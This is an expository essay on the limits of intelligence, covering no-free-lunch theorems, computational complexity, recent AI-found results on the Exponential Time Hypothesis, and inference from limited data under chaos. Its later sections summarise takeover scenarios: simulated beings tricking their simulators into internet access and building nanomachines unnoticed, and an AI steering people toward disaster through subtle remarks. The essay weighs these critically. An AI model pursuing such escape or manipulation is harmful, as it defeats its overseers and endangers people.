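Lattimore and Hutter propose assuming, in every domain, that simpler functions are more likely. They prove that some learner then beats a coin toss if the table is large enough and all but a fixed number of its rows are visible. Their learner predicts 1 whenever every visible output is 1. This works because, as the table grows, the function that outputs 1 everywhere is simple enough to keep a fixed share of the probability, while the few other functions that fit the data become less likely. In all other cases the learner does at least as well as chance.

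They call this result "extremely weak", since it guarantees only some advantage, however small. They also describe a learner that always chooses the simplest function that fits the data, and show that it needs well-chosen examples. Suppose the inputs are the sixteen four-digit binary strings and the correct output is the first digit. A learner who sees only the eight strings that start with 0 will probably conclude that the output is always 0, and get all the others wrong. Tossing a coin for each string to decide whether to include it in the examples very likely avoids this.

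Wolpert replies that Lattimore and Hutter have not refuted the theorems, because they assumed a particular prior. He is right, but their main aim was to show that one assumption could work in every domain with some structure, and a proof that starts from an assumption can show that.

A preference for simplicity helps much less in search. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, prove that under this preference some methods outperform others once the search space is large enough. But they also prove that the expected number of points any method must check to find a maximum still grows in proportion to the size of the space.

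The cause is a type of function that is simple but hard to search. A "needle-in-a-haystack" function is 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else. With 1,048,576 points, describing the needle's position takes only 20 bits, whereas describing a typical yes-or-no function on the same points takes about a million. A simplicity prior therefore gives needle functions substantial weight. If the needle is equally likely to be anywhere, searching for it is as slow as the guessing game that allowed only questions about single items. Everitt and colleagues caution against too much pessimism, because the constants in their bounds may be tiny and leave room for large differences between real methods. Still, a reasoner can have the right general assumption about the world and be unable to search quickly.

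Goldblum and colleagues looked for the same preference in the neural networks of the time. In one experiment, they took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertisement clicks, and turned each row into an image with one pixel per column. They trained networks designed for computer vision on these images. Neighbouring pixels were unrelated, so the networks' built-in assumptions about pictures were useless or harmful, but the networks still predicted well. A mathematical bound on their error, based only on the simplicity of the trained networks, came close to their actual error rates.

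Another experiment used GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and number sequences generated from short arithmetic expressions, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + i) × i, where i counts up from 0. The probability that GPT-3 gave a sequence fell exponentially as the shortest expression for it grew longer, and this bias towards simple sequences was stronger in larger versions of the model. GPT-3 could have learned the bias from its training text, so the researchers also sampled from untrained copies of the older model GPT-2 with random settings. These showed the bias too, so at least part of it must come from the design of the networks.

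Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the theorems are "not directly" relevant to building real systems and give no reason to design a separate learner for each problem. As evidence that choosing a learner can be automated, they consider using cross-validation to select the best of 100 million models on 20,000 held-back examples. They calculate a probability above 99% that the chosen model's error rate on new data from the same source will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate on those examples.

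This is compatible with Wolpert's tie. If the labels were random, all 100 million models would score within a few points of 50% on the held-back examples and about 50% on new ones. The guarantee would hold even though no model could predict the labels. It ensures that a good score is genuine, but a good score is possible only if the data has structure. The experiments show that such structure is common in the datasets people collect, but not that it exists everywhere, and people are more likely to collect and share data in which they expect to find a pattern.

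Ebtekar and colleagues address the problem that "simple" depends on the reference computer. They accept that almost any prior favours simplicity on some computer, and propose using one with access to everything the learner already knows. The text of *Hamlet* is long, for example, but it is simple for a computer with internet access, which can fetch it with a one-line command. Solomonoff's predictor then favours whatever the learner can easily access. The researchers prove that, apart from a constant that depends on the machine, a rival can predict better only to the extent that its program contains information about the data that the learner lacked.

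This counters the claim that any general learner must be mediocre, because on each sequence of data, a single predictor predicts nearly as well as every specialist that has no inside information. The data may still be unpredictable, and the predictor needs unlimited computation. However, Ebtekar and colleagues see preliminary evidence that modern neural networks roughly approximate such a predictor. For instance, randomly chosen settings of a wide network are disproportionately likely to compute something that a much narrower network could also compute. It is still unknown whether this extends to a bias toward all short programs.

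### LeCun and Hassabis

The theorems came up in a public dispute in December 2025 between Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who was about to leave Meta, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist and called the idea "complete BS". He argued that people seem general only to themselves and are in fact specialised. As an example, he said they play chess badly because they cannot hold enough possible continuations in memory. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports these remarks and Hassabis's reply on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect".

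Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which the Legg-Hutter score measures. Hassabis calls a system general if its architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He considers brains and today's large AI models to be approximate Turing machines, and therefore general. He conceded that any finite system must specialise somewhat in the kinds of problem it learns from, and that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen may not play optimally. But Hassabis found it more remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747.

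LeCun answered at greater length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which he wrote with three co-authors. They deny confusing generality with universality, because in their view people have neither. Even if brains are approximately Turing machines, which they do not find obvious, they argue that people with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They write, "We feel general because we can't perceive our ...".

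Hassabis's definition is too broad. An old desktop computer with extra memory could also run any program, but someone would have to find the right program first. The computer could search for it by trying every program in turn, but the search time grows exponentially with the program's length. People differ from such a machine in how much they can learn with the resources they have, so a useful definition of generality has to mention resources.

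The reply by Goldfeder and colleagues has a different weakness, because it counts functions that nothing could learn. A typical function of 100 yes-or-no inputs has no description much shorter than its full table, which has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) rows, too many for any brain or computer to store. Nearly all possible functions are therefore beyond every possible mind, human or machine, so this limit does not make the human mind specialised.

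### Chess, energy and specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue from chess. They write that Carlsen "is not objectively good at chess", but only good by human standards, since it is not particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better. They take this as evidence that people can adapt well only to tasks that mattered in their evolution. The comparison with computers shows that human play is far from optimal, but a mind can be general without being optimal.

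Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with finite energy will do better if it concentrates on a finite set of tasks. If it spreads its energy over infinitely many, the share for each task approaches zero. They present this as another way to frame the no-free-lunch theorem, but it is a separate argument, because the theorems would hold even if energy were unlimited.

The argument also assumes that each task needs its own share of energy in advance. A pocket calculator uses one procedure to add any two numbers that fit its display, so it doesn't need energy set aside for each pair. A learning method can likewise cover many different problems and use energy on each one only when it comes up. Finite energy limits how many tasks a system will ever perform, which may be fewer than the number it could perform if asked.

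Goldfeder and colleagues have a stronger case for specialists when the list of tasks is finite. AlphaFold, an AI system built to predict the shapes of proteins, made dramatic progress by concentrating on that task. They conclude that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. With fixed resources, a specialist can devote all its capacity to one task, while a generalist has to divide its capacity among several. How much this hurts the generalist's performance depends on how much the tasks have in common. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can improve performance when the tasks share structure, and can harm it when they compete for the same capacity. They also allow for a single system that contains specialised parts and sends each task to the right one. Such a system could fold both proteins and laundry, and whether it counts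 as one generalist or a team of specialists depends partly on where one draws its boundary.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" in place of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Such a system could learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks they cannot do. The researchers would measure it by how fast it acquires new skills, but they leave open what counts as useful.

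Aiming to learn tasks rather than perform them does not avoid the theorems, which already apply to learners. Averaged over all functions, no system adapts faster than another. The proposal is feasible because it restricts the tasks to human and useful ones, but supporters of AGI can make the same restriction, and many do. Goldfeder and colleagues reject such definitions as inconsistent, arguing that a restricted ability is not general. They are therefore objecting to the word "general", though they believe the wording of a field's goal affects what researchers build. A system that met their definition would do better than people across the full range of human work, which is close to what most people mean by general intelligence.

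The arguments differ in whether they would still apply to a machine with unlimited time, memory and energy. Such a machine could work out every possible game of chess and play perfectly. It could train as hard for laundry as for proteins, so specialists would lose the advantage of concentrating their resources. But it still couldn't predict the unseen rows of a table without some prior assumption, because Wolpert's theorem limits what can be inferred from the data, not how much the learner can compute. Only more data would help, and if all functions were equally likely, the machine would have to see every row.

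## Which problems cannot be solved optimally by any computer?

A computer with unlimited time, unlimited memory and every relevant fact would still fail at some problems. Turing's 1936 paper, which introduced his machine, contained one of the first examples, and computer scientists now teach a version of it as the halting problem. The problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, eventually stops or runs forever. Running the program gives an answer only if it stops, because a program that has run for a million years might still stop the next day.

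### Halting and incompleteness

Suppose a program H could correctly determine whether any program stops on a given input. A programmer could then write a second program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to determine whether that program would stop when given its own text. D runs forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts. This contradicts the assumption that H is always correct, so no such program can exist.

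The proof does not depend on how H works, so better hardware, training or design would not help. It also applies to people if a computer could simulate a brain. But it only rules out a single method that works for every case, and engineers often prove that a particular program stops.

Kurt Gödel had found a related limit on proof in 1931. He showed that for any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic and that a program could list, some true statements about whole numbers have no proof from those axioms. A similar result follows from the halting problem. If a set of such axioms proved only true statements, and proved for every program either that it stops or that it doesn't, a computer could solve the halting problem. It would go through all possible proofs, shortest first, until it reached the one about the program in question. No computer can solve the halting problem, so some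 program runs forever although the axioms cannot prove that it does.

One such program searches for a contradiction in standard set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. Stefan O'Rear wrote it as a Turing machine with 748 states. If set theory is consistent, the machine never stops, but set theory cannot prove this. Adding the consistency of set theory as a new axiom would settle this case but leave another one open. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that human mathematicians escape the limit because they can see that such statements are true. But they can do so only by trusting that their axioms are consistent, and they may be wrong. Gottlob Frege trusted his own system until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1902.

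### Problems with no fastest program

Even a problem that computers can solve may have no fastest program. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that for some problems, every program that solves them can be replaced by a far faster one, and the speedup can be almost any size. For example, there is a problem for which every program has an alternative that needs at most t steps wherever the first needs 2^t, on all but finitely many instances. If the first program takes 2^1,000,000 steps on some large instance, the second takes at most a million, and a third may take only 20. No instance ever gets down to zero steps, because each speedup can begin at larger instances than the last.

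Such a problem has no optimal solver, because for every program that solves it, a much faster one exists. Blum later proved that no general procedure can always find the faster program from the slower one. He also constructed these problems specially to prove that they exist, so they are weak evidence about the problems that people need to solve.

Leonid Levin showed in 1973 that problems whose answers are easy to check do have an algorithm that theorists count as optimal up to a constant factor. His universal search runs every possible program at once and checks whatever they print, giving each ℓ-bit program a share of the time proportional to 2^(−ℓ). If some ℓ-bit program can find and check a solution in t steps, universal search finds one in roughly 2^ℓ × t steps. The factor 2^ℓ is constant because it does not grow with the size of the instance, but for a 1,000-bit program, which is about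 125 characters of text, it is about 10³⁰¹.

Hutter reduced the factor to 5 in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002). His algorithm spends part of its time searching all possible proofs for one that a program solves the problem within a stated time. It spends most of the rest running the best program found so far. It avoids Blum's theorem by ignoring any program without such a proof. The smaller factor comes with an added constant, which is the time needed to reach the right proof. If that proof is 10,000 bits long, there are about 10³⁰¹⁰ candidates of the same length.

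Universal search is therefore as fast as any other program on a very wide range of problems, in the sense theorists usually use, which ignores constant factors. It is a short program that anyone can write, but nobody uses it. A good programmer's advantage over universal search lies entirely in the constant factor that this sense of "optimal" leaves out.

### P, NP and 3-SAT

Practical limits depend on how quickly the number of steps grows with the size of the instance. A problem belongs to the class P if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the instance's size, such as n³. It belongs to NP if a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it.

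The standard example of a problem in NP is 3-SAT. An instance is a formula such as "(A or B or not C) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C)", in which every bracket has at most three terms. The problem is to decide whether the letters can be set to true or false so that every bracket is true. Setting A false, B true and C false works here. Checking a solution like this is quick, but finding one may take much longer. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, explains that trying every possibility for n variables takes 2ⁿ steps, while a branching method from 1985 takes about 1.618ⁿ. For 100 variables, the branching method reduces the number of steps from about 10³⁰ to about 10²¹.

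Faster computers help little against growth of this kind. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the effective computing power available to AI, which counts better algorithms as well as more and better chips, grows about tenfold a year. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by 10 billion. With that increase, trying every possibility could handle 33 more variables, and the 1985 method could handle about 48 more.

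3-SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP. Bill Gasarch considers this the better of two reasons to think that no such algorithm exists (*3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!*, Computational Complexity, 2026). The other is that many people have looked for one and failed. He points out that neither reason is a proof.

### Which limits have proofs?

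Some limits on running time do have proofs. In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that any algorithm for deciding who wins from a given position of chess on an n-by-n board must take exponential time in the worst case. The proof depends on a version of the halting argument in which a program simulates any other program up to a time limit and then gives the opposite answer. This argument shows that some problems can be solved in exponential time but not in polynomial time, and Fraenkel and Lichtenstein showed that large-board chess is at least as hard as any of these.

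Their theorem does not apply to ordinary chess, which has a fixed board and a finite number of positions. A computer could look up the right move for any position in a complete table, although the table would be far too large to build.

By the end of 2026, the best-known limits had very different standing:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| No program can solve the halting problem | Proved in 1936 |
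| Chess on an n-by-n board takes exponential time | Proved in 1981 |
| 3-SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm (P differs from NP) | Unproved, widely believed |
| 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above 0 | Refuted in October 2026 |
| Finding three numbers in a list of n that add up to 0 takes about n² steps | Refuted in October 2026 |
| 3-SAT cannot be solved in 2^(n^0.99) steps | Unproved |

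### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The fourth claim in the table is the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It is stronger than P ≠ NP, because even an algorithm that took 2^(√n) steps, far slower than polynomial time, would refute it. Researchers derived hundreds of other limits from ETH. About two years before the refutation, Gasarch drafted a post that called ETH "widely believed", and he printed the draft unchanged afterwards. He based his belief on his own opinion and on the fact that many people had tried to find faster algorithms. He regretted that ETH lacked the kind of support that NP-completeness gives to P ≠ NP.

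OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that one of its models had refuted ETH, and Anthropic released another refutation almost immediately. Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) records that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Both algorithms count all the solutions of a formula, which is more than the problem requires.

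Lance Fortnow gives OpenAI's bound in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a polynomial factor, the number of steps is at most

2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n))

where C is a constant. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every fixed c, and this is what ETH had ruled out. It shrinks extremely slowly. If C were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent would be n for 2¹⁶ (65,536) variables, which is no better than trying everything. It would be 0.75n for 2⁶⁴ variables and 0.5n for 2²⁵⁶, a number not far below the usual estimates for the atoms in the observable universe.

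Both companies had their proofs checked in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. OpenAI's Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound that still refutes ETH. Lean does not check whether a formal statement means what its readers think it means, so people have to check that themselves. Stefan Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, did this for OpenAI's proof and found the statement correct. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that experts still have to turn into understanding. Impagliazzo and Paturi, who proposed ETH, are among the experts who agreed to study the refutation.

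In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider also used the settings in OpenAI's paper to calculate how large a formula must be before the new algorithm stops trying every possibility. The version that attains the bound above searches exhaustively on every formula with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. The simpler version in the main text needs at least 2^(10^10) variables before it does anything else. On any formula that a computer could store, OpenAI's algorithm is therefore an exhaustive search.

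Later versions may lower the threshold, but other new algorithms also bring little practical gain. Classical computers can simulate a quantum computer by counting the solutions of a 3-SAT formula, so the new counting algorithms could have reduced the advantage of quantum computers. *Implications of Sub-Exponential Counting for Quantum Advantage* (2026) concludes that they probably make no significant difference and are unlikely to be practical. Anthropic's new algorithm for finding three numbers that add up to 0 takes about n^1.9992 steps instead of n². For a list of a billion numbers, this saves less than 2% of the steps, even if the new method has no extra overhead.

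The refutation also doesn't automatically extend to other problems in NP. Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest round trip through n cities. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, and translating the problem into 3-SAT requires too many variables. If 100 cities became 10,000 variables, for example, an algorithm that halved the exponent for the formula would still need 2^5,000 steps, compared with 2^100 for the direct method.

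Most of the limits derived from ETH survive with a small change if an older, weaker hypothesis is true. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, return to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. This hypothesis allows 3-SAT to be solved in slightly fewer than 2^(cn) steps, but not in 2^(n^0.99), or with any other fixed power of n below 1 in the exponent. The new algorithms are consistent with this, because n log log n / √(log n) eventually exceeds every such power.

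One derived limit concerns finding a round trip that visits every point of a flat network exactly once. Under ETH, the exponent in the running time must grow at least as fast as √n. Under the older hypothesis, it must grow faster than n raised to any power below ½. Brunner and colleagues also list successively weaker hypotheses to fall back on if more of them are refuted. The list ends with P = NP, in which case they suggest studying how large the power of n in the running time has to be.

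Before October 2026, ETH was weak evidence that no AI, however intelligent, would ever find a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT. It rested on the failure of a few thousand people to find one, and a different kind of mind might succeed where they failed. The refutation also counts against expecting machines that overturn such limits to overcome the practical difficulties too, because it changed what theorists believe about arbitrarily large formulas but made no real formula easier to solve.

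### Approximate answers

A solver that cannot find the best answer may still find a good one. The maximum-cut problem is to divide a group of people into two teams so that as many pairs of enemies as possible are on opposite sides. Tossing a coin for each person separates half of these pairs on average. In 1995, Michel Goemans and David Williamson published a polynomial-time algorithm that achieves at least 87.8% of the best possible result. Johan Håstad then proved that guaranteeing more than 94.1% is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. For decades, nobody knew whether an efficient algorithm could guarantee a result between these figures, such as 90%.

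The answer depended on the unique games conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. In a unique game, each variable gets one label from a fixed list, and each rule covers a pair of variables. Once one variable in a pair has a label, exactly one label for the other satisfies the rule. If all the rules can hold at once, a solution is easy to find by choosing a first label and following the rules from there. But Khot conjectured that when a few rules have to fail and the list of labels is long enough, it is NP-hard even to distinguish games in which 99% of the rules can hold from games in which no more than 1% can.

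An OpenAI model proved the conjecture in 2026, and the proof has a Lean version. Khot and three colleagues had already shown that if the conjecture is true and P differs from NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for the maximum-cut problem can guarantee more than the 87.8% of the maximum that Goemans and Williamson's algorithm guarantees. A similar limit applies to choosing the fewest street corners from which guards can watch every street. A simple method never uses more than twice the minimum, but if P differs from NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee using at most 1.99 times the minimum.

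Giving up optimality therefore makes the limits much milder, but does not remove them. A guarantee of 87.8% is good enough for many purposes, and an algorithm often does better than its guarantee. Prasad Raghavendra proved in 2008 that, if the conjecture is true, a single standard technique gives essentially the best possible guarantee for every problem in a large family, which includes maximum cut and the approximate version of 3-SAT. This is closer to one best solver for many problems than anything else in complexity theory, but the technique is best only among polynomial-time methods, and only when they are compared by their worst results.

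The proof came in a release of 722 manuscripts on 6 October 2026, which resolved 372 major open problems. In Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), Fortnow writes that the release might amount to more progress in theoretical computer science than the previous three decades combined. He adds that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems given to it, and that none of the results brought P versus NP any closer to an answer. A system can therefore achieve more than any human mathematician and still fail at most of the problems it tries. The remaining problems are not necessarily beyond AI, since ETH was refuted within three weeks of the release.

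### Are the worst cases rare?

All these limits concern the worst case, and real instances may be much easier. Programs for satisfiability (SAT) problems are good evidence of this. Current SAT solvers, such as Kissat and CaDiCaL, routinely handle formulas with millions of variables. Many of these formulas come from checking chips and software for errors. The solvers guess a value for one variable, work out what else must follow, and continue until they find a solution or a contradiction. After a contradiction, the solver works out which guesses caused it and adds a clause that rules out that combination. This method takes advantage of the great deal of structure in the formulas that engineers produce.

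The same method can fail on small formulas. A formula stating that 21 pigeons fit into 20 holes, with at most one pigeon in each, needs only 420 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. A child can see by counting that it has no solution. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the kind of reasoning behind these solvers needs exponentially many steps as the number of pigeons grows, because it has no rule for counting. Programmers can add such a rule, which makes the problem easy. The difficulty is therefore specific to one method, whereas Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's theorem about chess applies to every method.

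How rare the hard cases are also depends on where the instances come from. Random 3-SAT formulas are mostly easy if they have far fewer or far more than about 4.3 clauses per variable. Near that ratio, the best solvers can fail on a formula that has no solution, even with well under a thousand variables. Cryptographers try to construct problems whose typical instances are hard, because a code would be useless if only its worst case resisted attack. The objection holds for most of the formulas that engineers happen to encounter, but not for instances chosen by an opponent.

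### Is human-like intelligence too hard to learn?

Iris van Rooij and colleagues apply complexity theory to the problem of building AI in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They claim to prove that no efficient method can produce human-like intelligence by learning from data, and conclude that AI systems built in the near future will be "decoys" at best.

In one thought experiment, an engineer can use any learning method and collect as many examples as time allows of how people behave in different situations. The engineer has to find a program of limited size that responds to new situations in a human-like way. The program only has to beat random guessing, by a margin that does not shrink too quickly as the descriptions of the situations get longer.

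The proof shows that a method for this task would also solve a problem already known to be NP-hard. In that problem, one is given a source of examples and a size limit, and it is guaranteed that either some program within the limit gets every example right or none does noticeably better than chance. One can find out which by running the learning method on the examples and testing the resulting program on new ones. If it beats chance, a perfect program exists. An efficient learning method would therefore give an efficient randomised algorithm for every problem in NP, which almost no computer scientist expects.

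Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof by van Rooij and colleagues makes an unjustified assumption about where the examples come from. It requires the learning method to succeed on every source for which a small perfect program exists, including sources built to encode hard formulas. Human behaviour is only one source, and van Rooij and colleagues do not show that it resembles the hard ones. Guerzhoy adds that a repaired proof would need an exact definition of "human-like" and would have to consider the built-in biases of particular learning methods, which affect which sources a method learns easily.

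Guerzhoy's objection is decisive against the theorem as a claim about AI. Every step of the argument would apply equally if "how people behave in different situations" were replaced with "which digit people see in different images", yet programs learned to read handwritten digits in the twentieth century. The mistake resembles the one in the argument from the no-free-lunch theorems, which also draws a conclusion about the one source of data that matters from a result about all possible sources.

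Van Rooij and colleagues could correctly reply that digits are a tiny part of human life and that nobody has shown the whole of it to be learnable, but this doesn't prove that the task is intractable. Their own standard also weakens their argument, because it requires only results noticeably better than chance. After learning from examples, language models already predict what people will write far better than chance on almost any subject.

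## How far can better reasoning make up for missing information?

A chess player who knows the rules has all the information needed to find the best move and is limited only by how much they can compute. A doctor who doesn't know which of two drugs an unconscious patient has swallowed can't find out by reasoning alone, and needs evidence such as a blood test or a pill bottle.

Like a chess player, OpenAI's model needed no new observations to refute ETH, because the result followed from definitions that had been public for decades. In most other fields, people do not know in advance whether a problem requires better reasoning or more information. A disease may lack a cure because nobody has thought hard enough about the existing data, or because nobody has yet run the decisive experiment.

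### How much one answer can rule out

Suppose a laboratory has 1,024 blood samples, exactly one of them infected, and a test that can detect the infection in a mixture. Testing the samples one at a time could take 1,023 tests. Ten are enough if the staff number the samples from 0 to 1,023 in ten-digit binary. The first mixture contains a drop of every sample whose first digit is 1, the second a drop of every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on. Writing 1 for each positive result and 0 for each negative one, in order, gives the number of the infected sample.

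This plan saves up to 1,013 tests, and all ten can run at the same time. But no plan, however clever, can guarantee success with nine tests because, as in the guessing game, nine would give too few patterns of answers to tell all the samples apart.

More generally, suppose the answer to a question will be "yes" with probability p. A "yes" rules out possibilities with a total probability of 1 − p, and a "no" rules out possibilities with a total probability of p. The share that the questioner can expect to rule out is therefore

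p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

When all the possibilities are equally likely, the answer to a yes-or-no question rules out at most half of them on average. A single answer can rule out more by luck. If one of 1,024 samples is infected, testing one sample alone might find the infection and rule out the other 1,023, but on average it rules out only about 0.2% of the possibilities.

The bound rarely holds scientists back, since a single photograph contains the answers to millions of yes-or-no questions. A more common obstacle is that their data are not relevant to the question they want to answer.

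### A message from the stars

The best-known argument that a great deal can be inferred from little data is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008), part short story and part essay. Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, imagines an Earth where the average IQ is 140. One day the stars begin to flicker, one per second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. People record the changes as 1s and 0s, and after about seven weeks they have 4,194,304 of them, which form a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows. The next grid arrives ten years later.

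The grids are frames of a video from another universe, which has three dimensions of one kind and two of another. Scientists work out most of its physics from the first three frames. Much later, they conclude that their own universe is a simulation run by rather slow-witted aliens. They persuade the aliens to give them internet access, then build nanomachines in the aliens' world before the aliens notice. This takes the people half a billion years, which is three days for the aliens.

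Yudkowsky's argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Finite data limit what anyone can infer, but only in a few ways. One more bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, repetition adds nothing, and data reveal nothing about a quantity with which they have no correlation.
2. Scientists fall far short of these limits. Even Einstein, Yudkowsky writes, did not come "within a million light-years" of using sensory data efficiently.
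3. Thinkers can often find the right hypothesis before they have the data. Bernhard Riemann invented his curved geometries before Einstein had a use for them, and the laws of physics are not very complicated.
4. A superintelligence would compare with people as the people in the story compare with the aliens, and could put years' worth of thought into every frame.
5. Therefore, a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

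The premise about the limits is correct, and Solomonoff's predictor gives it an exact form. The premise about scientists is also plausible. An uncompressed 640-by-480 webcam image contains about 7.4 million bits, more than a whole grid in the story, and a person who glances at it uses very few of them. There is also a reason for choosing the third frame, since two frames show how fast the apple is moving and a third shows that it is speeding up.

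*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* describes the apple as part of a general point about how powerful superintelligences could be. But the example supports only the claim that a superintelligence would think of the right theory early, not that it would know which theory was right. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity changes Newton's predictions by roughly one part in a billion. Over a fall of one metre, that is about a nanometre, perhaps a million times less than the width that one webcam pixel covers. The video would look the same under both theories, so it could not be evidence for one over the other. Yudkowsky allows for this, writing that relativity might not be the dominant hypothesis.

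In the story, the whole planet spends ten years reasoning about the first grid and narrows the candidates to two leading theories. One involves the five-dimensional space, and the other a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. Only new data can decide between them, and the first 128 bits of the second grid are enough to discredit the automaton. The third grid, the first to carry information about acceleration, forces a major revision of the surviving theory. The people also learn a great deal from the aliens' own physics papers once they have internet access, and they need someone in the aliens' world to mix the contents of some vials.

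Some early readers raised similar points. One commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias doubted that an AI could deduce human psychology from a video of a falling rock, because any number of alien species could have made the same video. Another observed that Einstein had a well-functioning mind only because he was born into a rich world. The people in the story likewise bring centuries of mathematics and physics to the first grid, so they start with more than four million bits.

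Yudkowsky has also rejected weak evidence for his own claim. When readers of the forum LessWrong later discussed a program that had found physical laws in experimental data, he called the work "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo". He was agreeing with a critic who pointed out that the programmers had told the program to look for conserved quantities, and had chosen the situation because such quantities were useful there.

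### Why looking further ahead costs so much

Predicting the future is harder than explaining a video, because small gaps in the data can grow. A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Jeffrey Heninger (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, uses pinball as an example. Each time the ball hits a round bumper, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces, an initial uncertainty the size of an atom grows to the size of a bumper, since 5¹² is about 244 million.

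More accurate measurement helps, but each extra step of prediction requires multiplying the accuracy again. The table compares pinball with a hypothetical weather system in which errors double every two days.

| Improvement in the first measurement | Extra bounces of pinball | Extra days of weather |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | about 4 | about 20 |
| 1,000,000 times | about 9 | about 40 |
| 1,000,000,000 times | about 13 | about 60 |

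A thousandfold improvement halves the initial error about ten times. With each halving, the forecast takes two days longer to reach the same error, so a thousandfold improvement adds about 20 days and a billionfold improvement adds only about 60.

Heninger and Johnson (2023) conclude in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that intelligence can improve some abilities only up to a limit. People are already close to that limit in noughts and crosses because the game is easy. They may also be close to it when predicting chaotic systems, where the task is so hard that nobody can do much better. Quantum physics rules out perfect measurement, and in some systems atomic-scale uncertainty grows to a visible size surprisingly quickly.

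Some averages can be predicted even in chaotic systems. Past records show how often it rains in London in a given month, for example, even though nobody can forecast whether it will rain there on a particular day next year. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence could be better than people at finding such regularities. They add that in some systems the averages can change unpredictably, and that a system may have several quite different patterns of behaviour, depending on how it starts.

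There is evidence of chaos in individual neurons and small networks of neurons, but whether it makes a whole person's behaviour unpredictable is an open question. If it does, some scenarios involving AI become less plausible. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes one in which an AI says something that slightly changes a listener's tone of voice in their next conversation, setting off a chain of events that ends in disaster. To plan this, the AI would have to predict each person's reaction in detail.

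A simpler plan might not need such predictions. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits what an AI could do, but argues that these limits would not stop it from outsmarting humanity. A commenter on LessWrong adds that a system asked for plans would produce ones that do not depend on predicting unpredictable events, and that it could be far more intelligent than people without being omniscient.

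Both replies are correct but limited. A pilot can correct for each gust of wind as it comes instead of predicting it, and a farmer who cannot forecast a drought can build a reservoir. But these methods replace a long prediction with repeated observation or spare capacity, which require resources of their own. Plans can still be made much better despite chaos, but chaos counts against the idea that a sufficiently intelligent planner could work out the whole course of events in advance.

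### Is two weeks the limit for weather forecasts?

Meteorologists have long put the limit for detailed weather forecasts at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this figure to a 1966 report in which Jule Charney and colleagues found that errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days.

Edward Lorenz then gave a reason to think that no measurement could overcome the limit. In the table above, every further thousandfold improvement adds another 20 days to the forecast. But errors in small features of the weather grow faster than errors in large ones, so each halving of the initial error may add less time than the last. If the first halving added four days, the second two, the third one and so on, the total gain could never exceed eight days, however good the instruments became.

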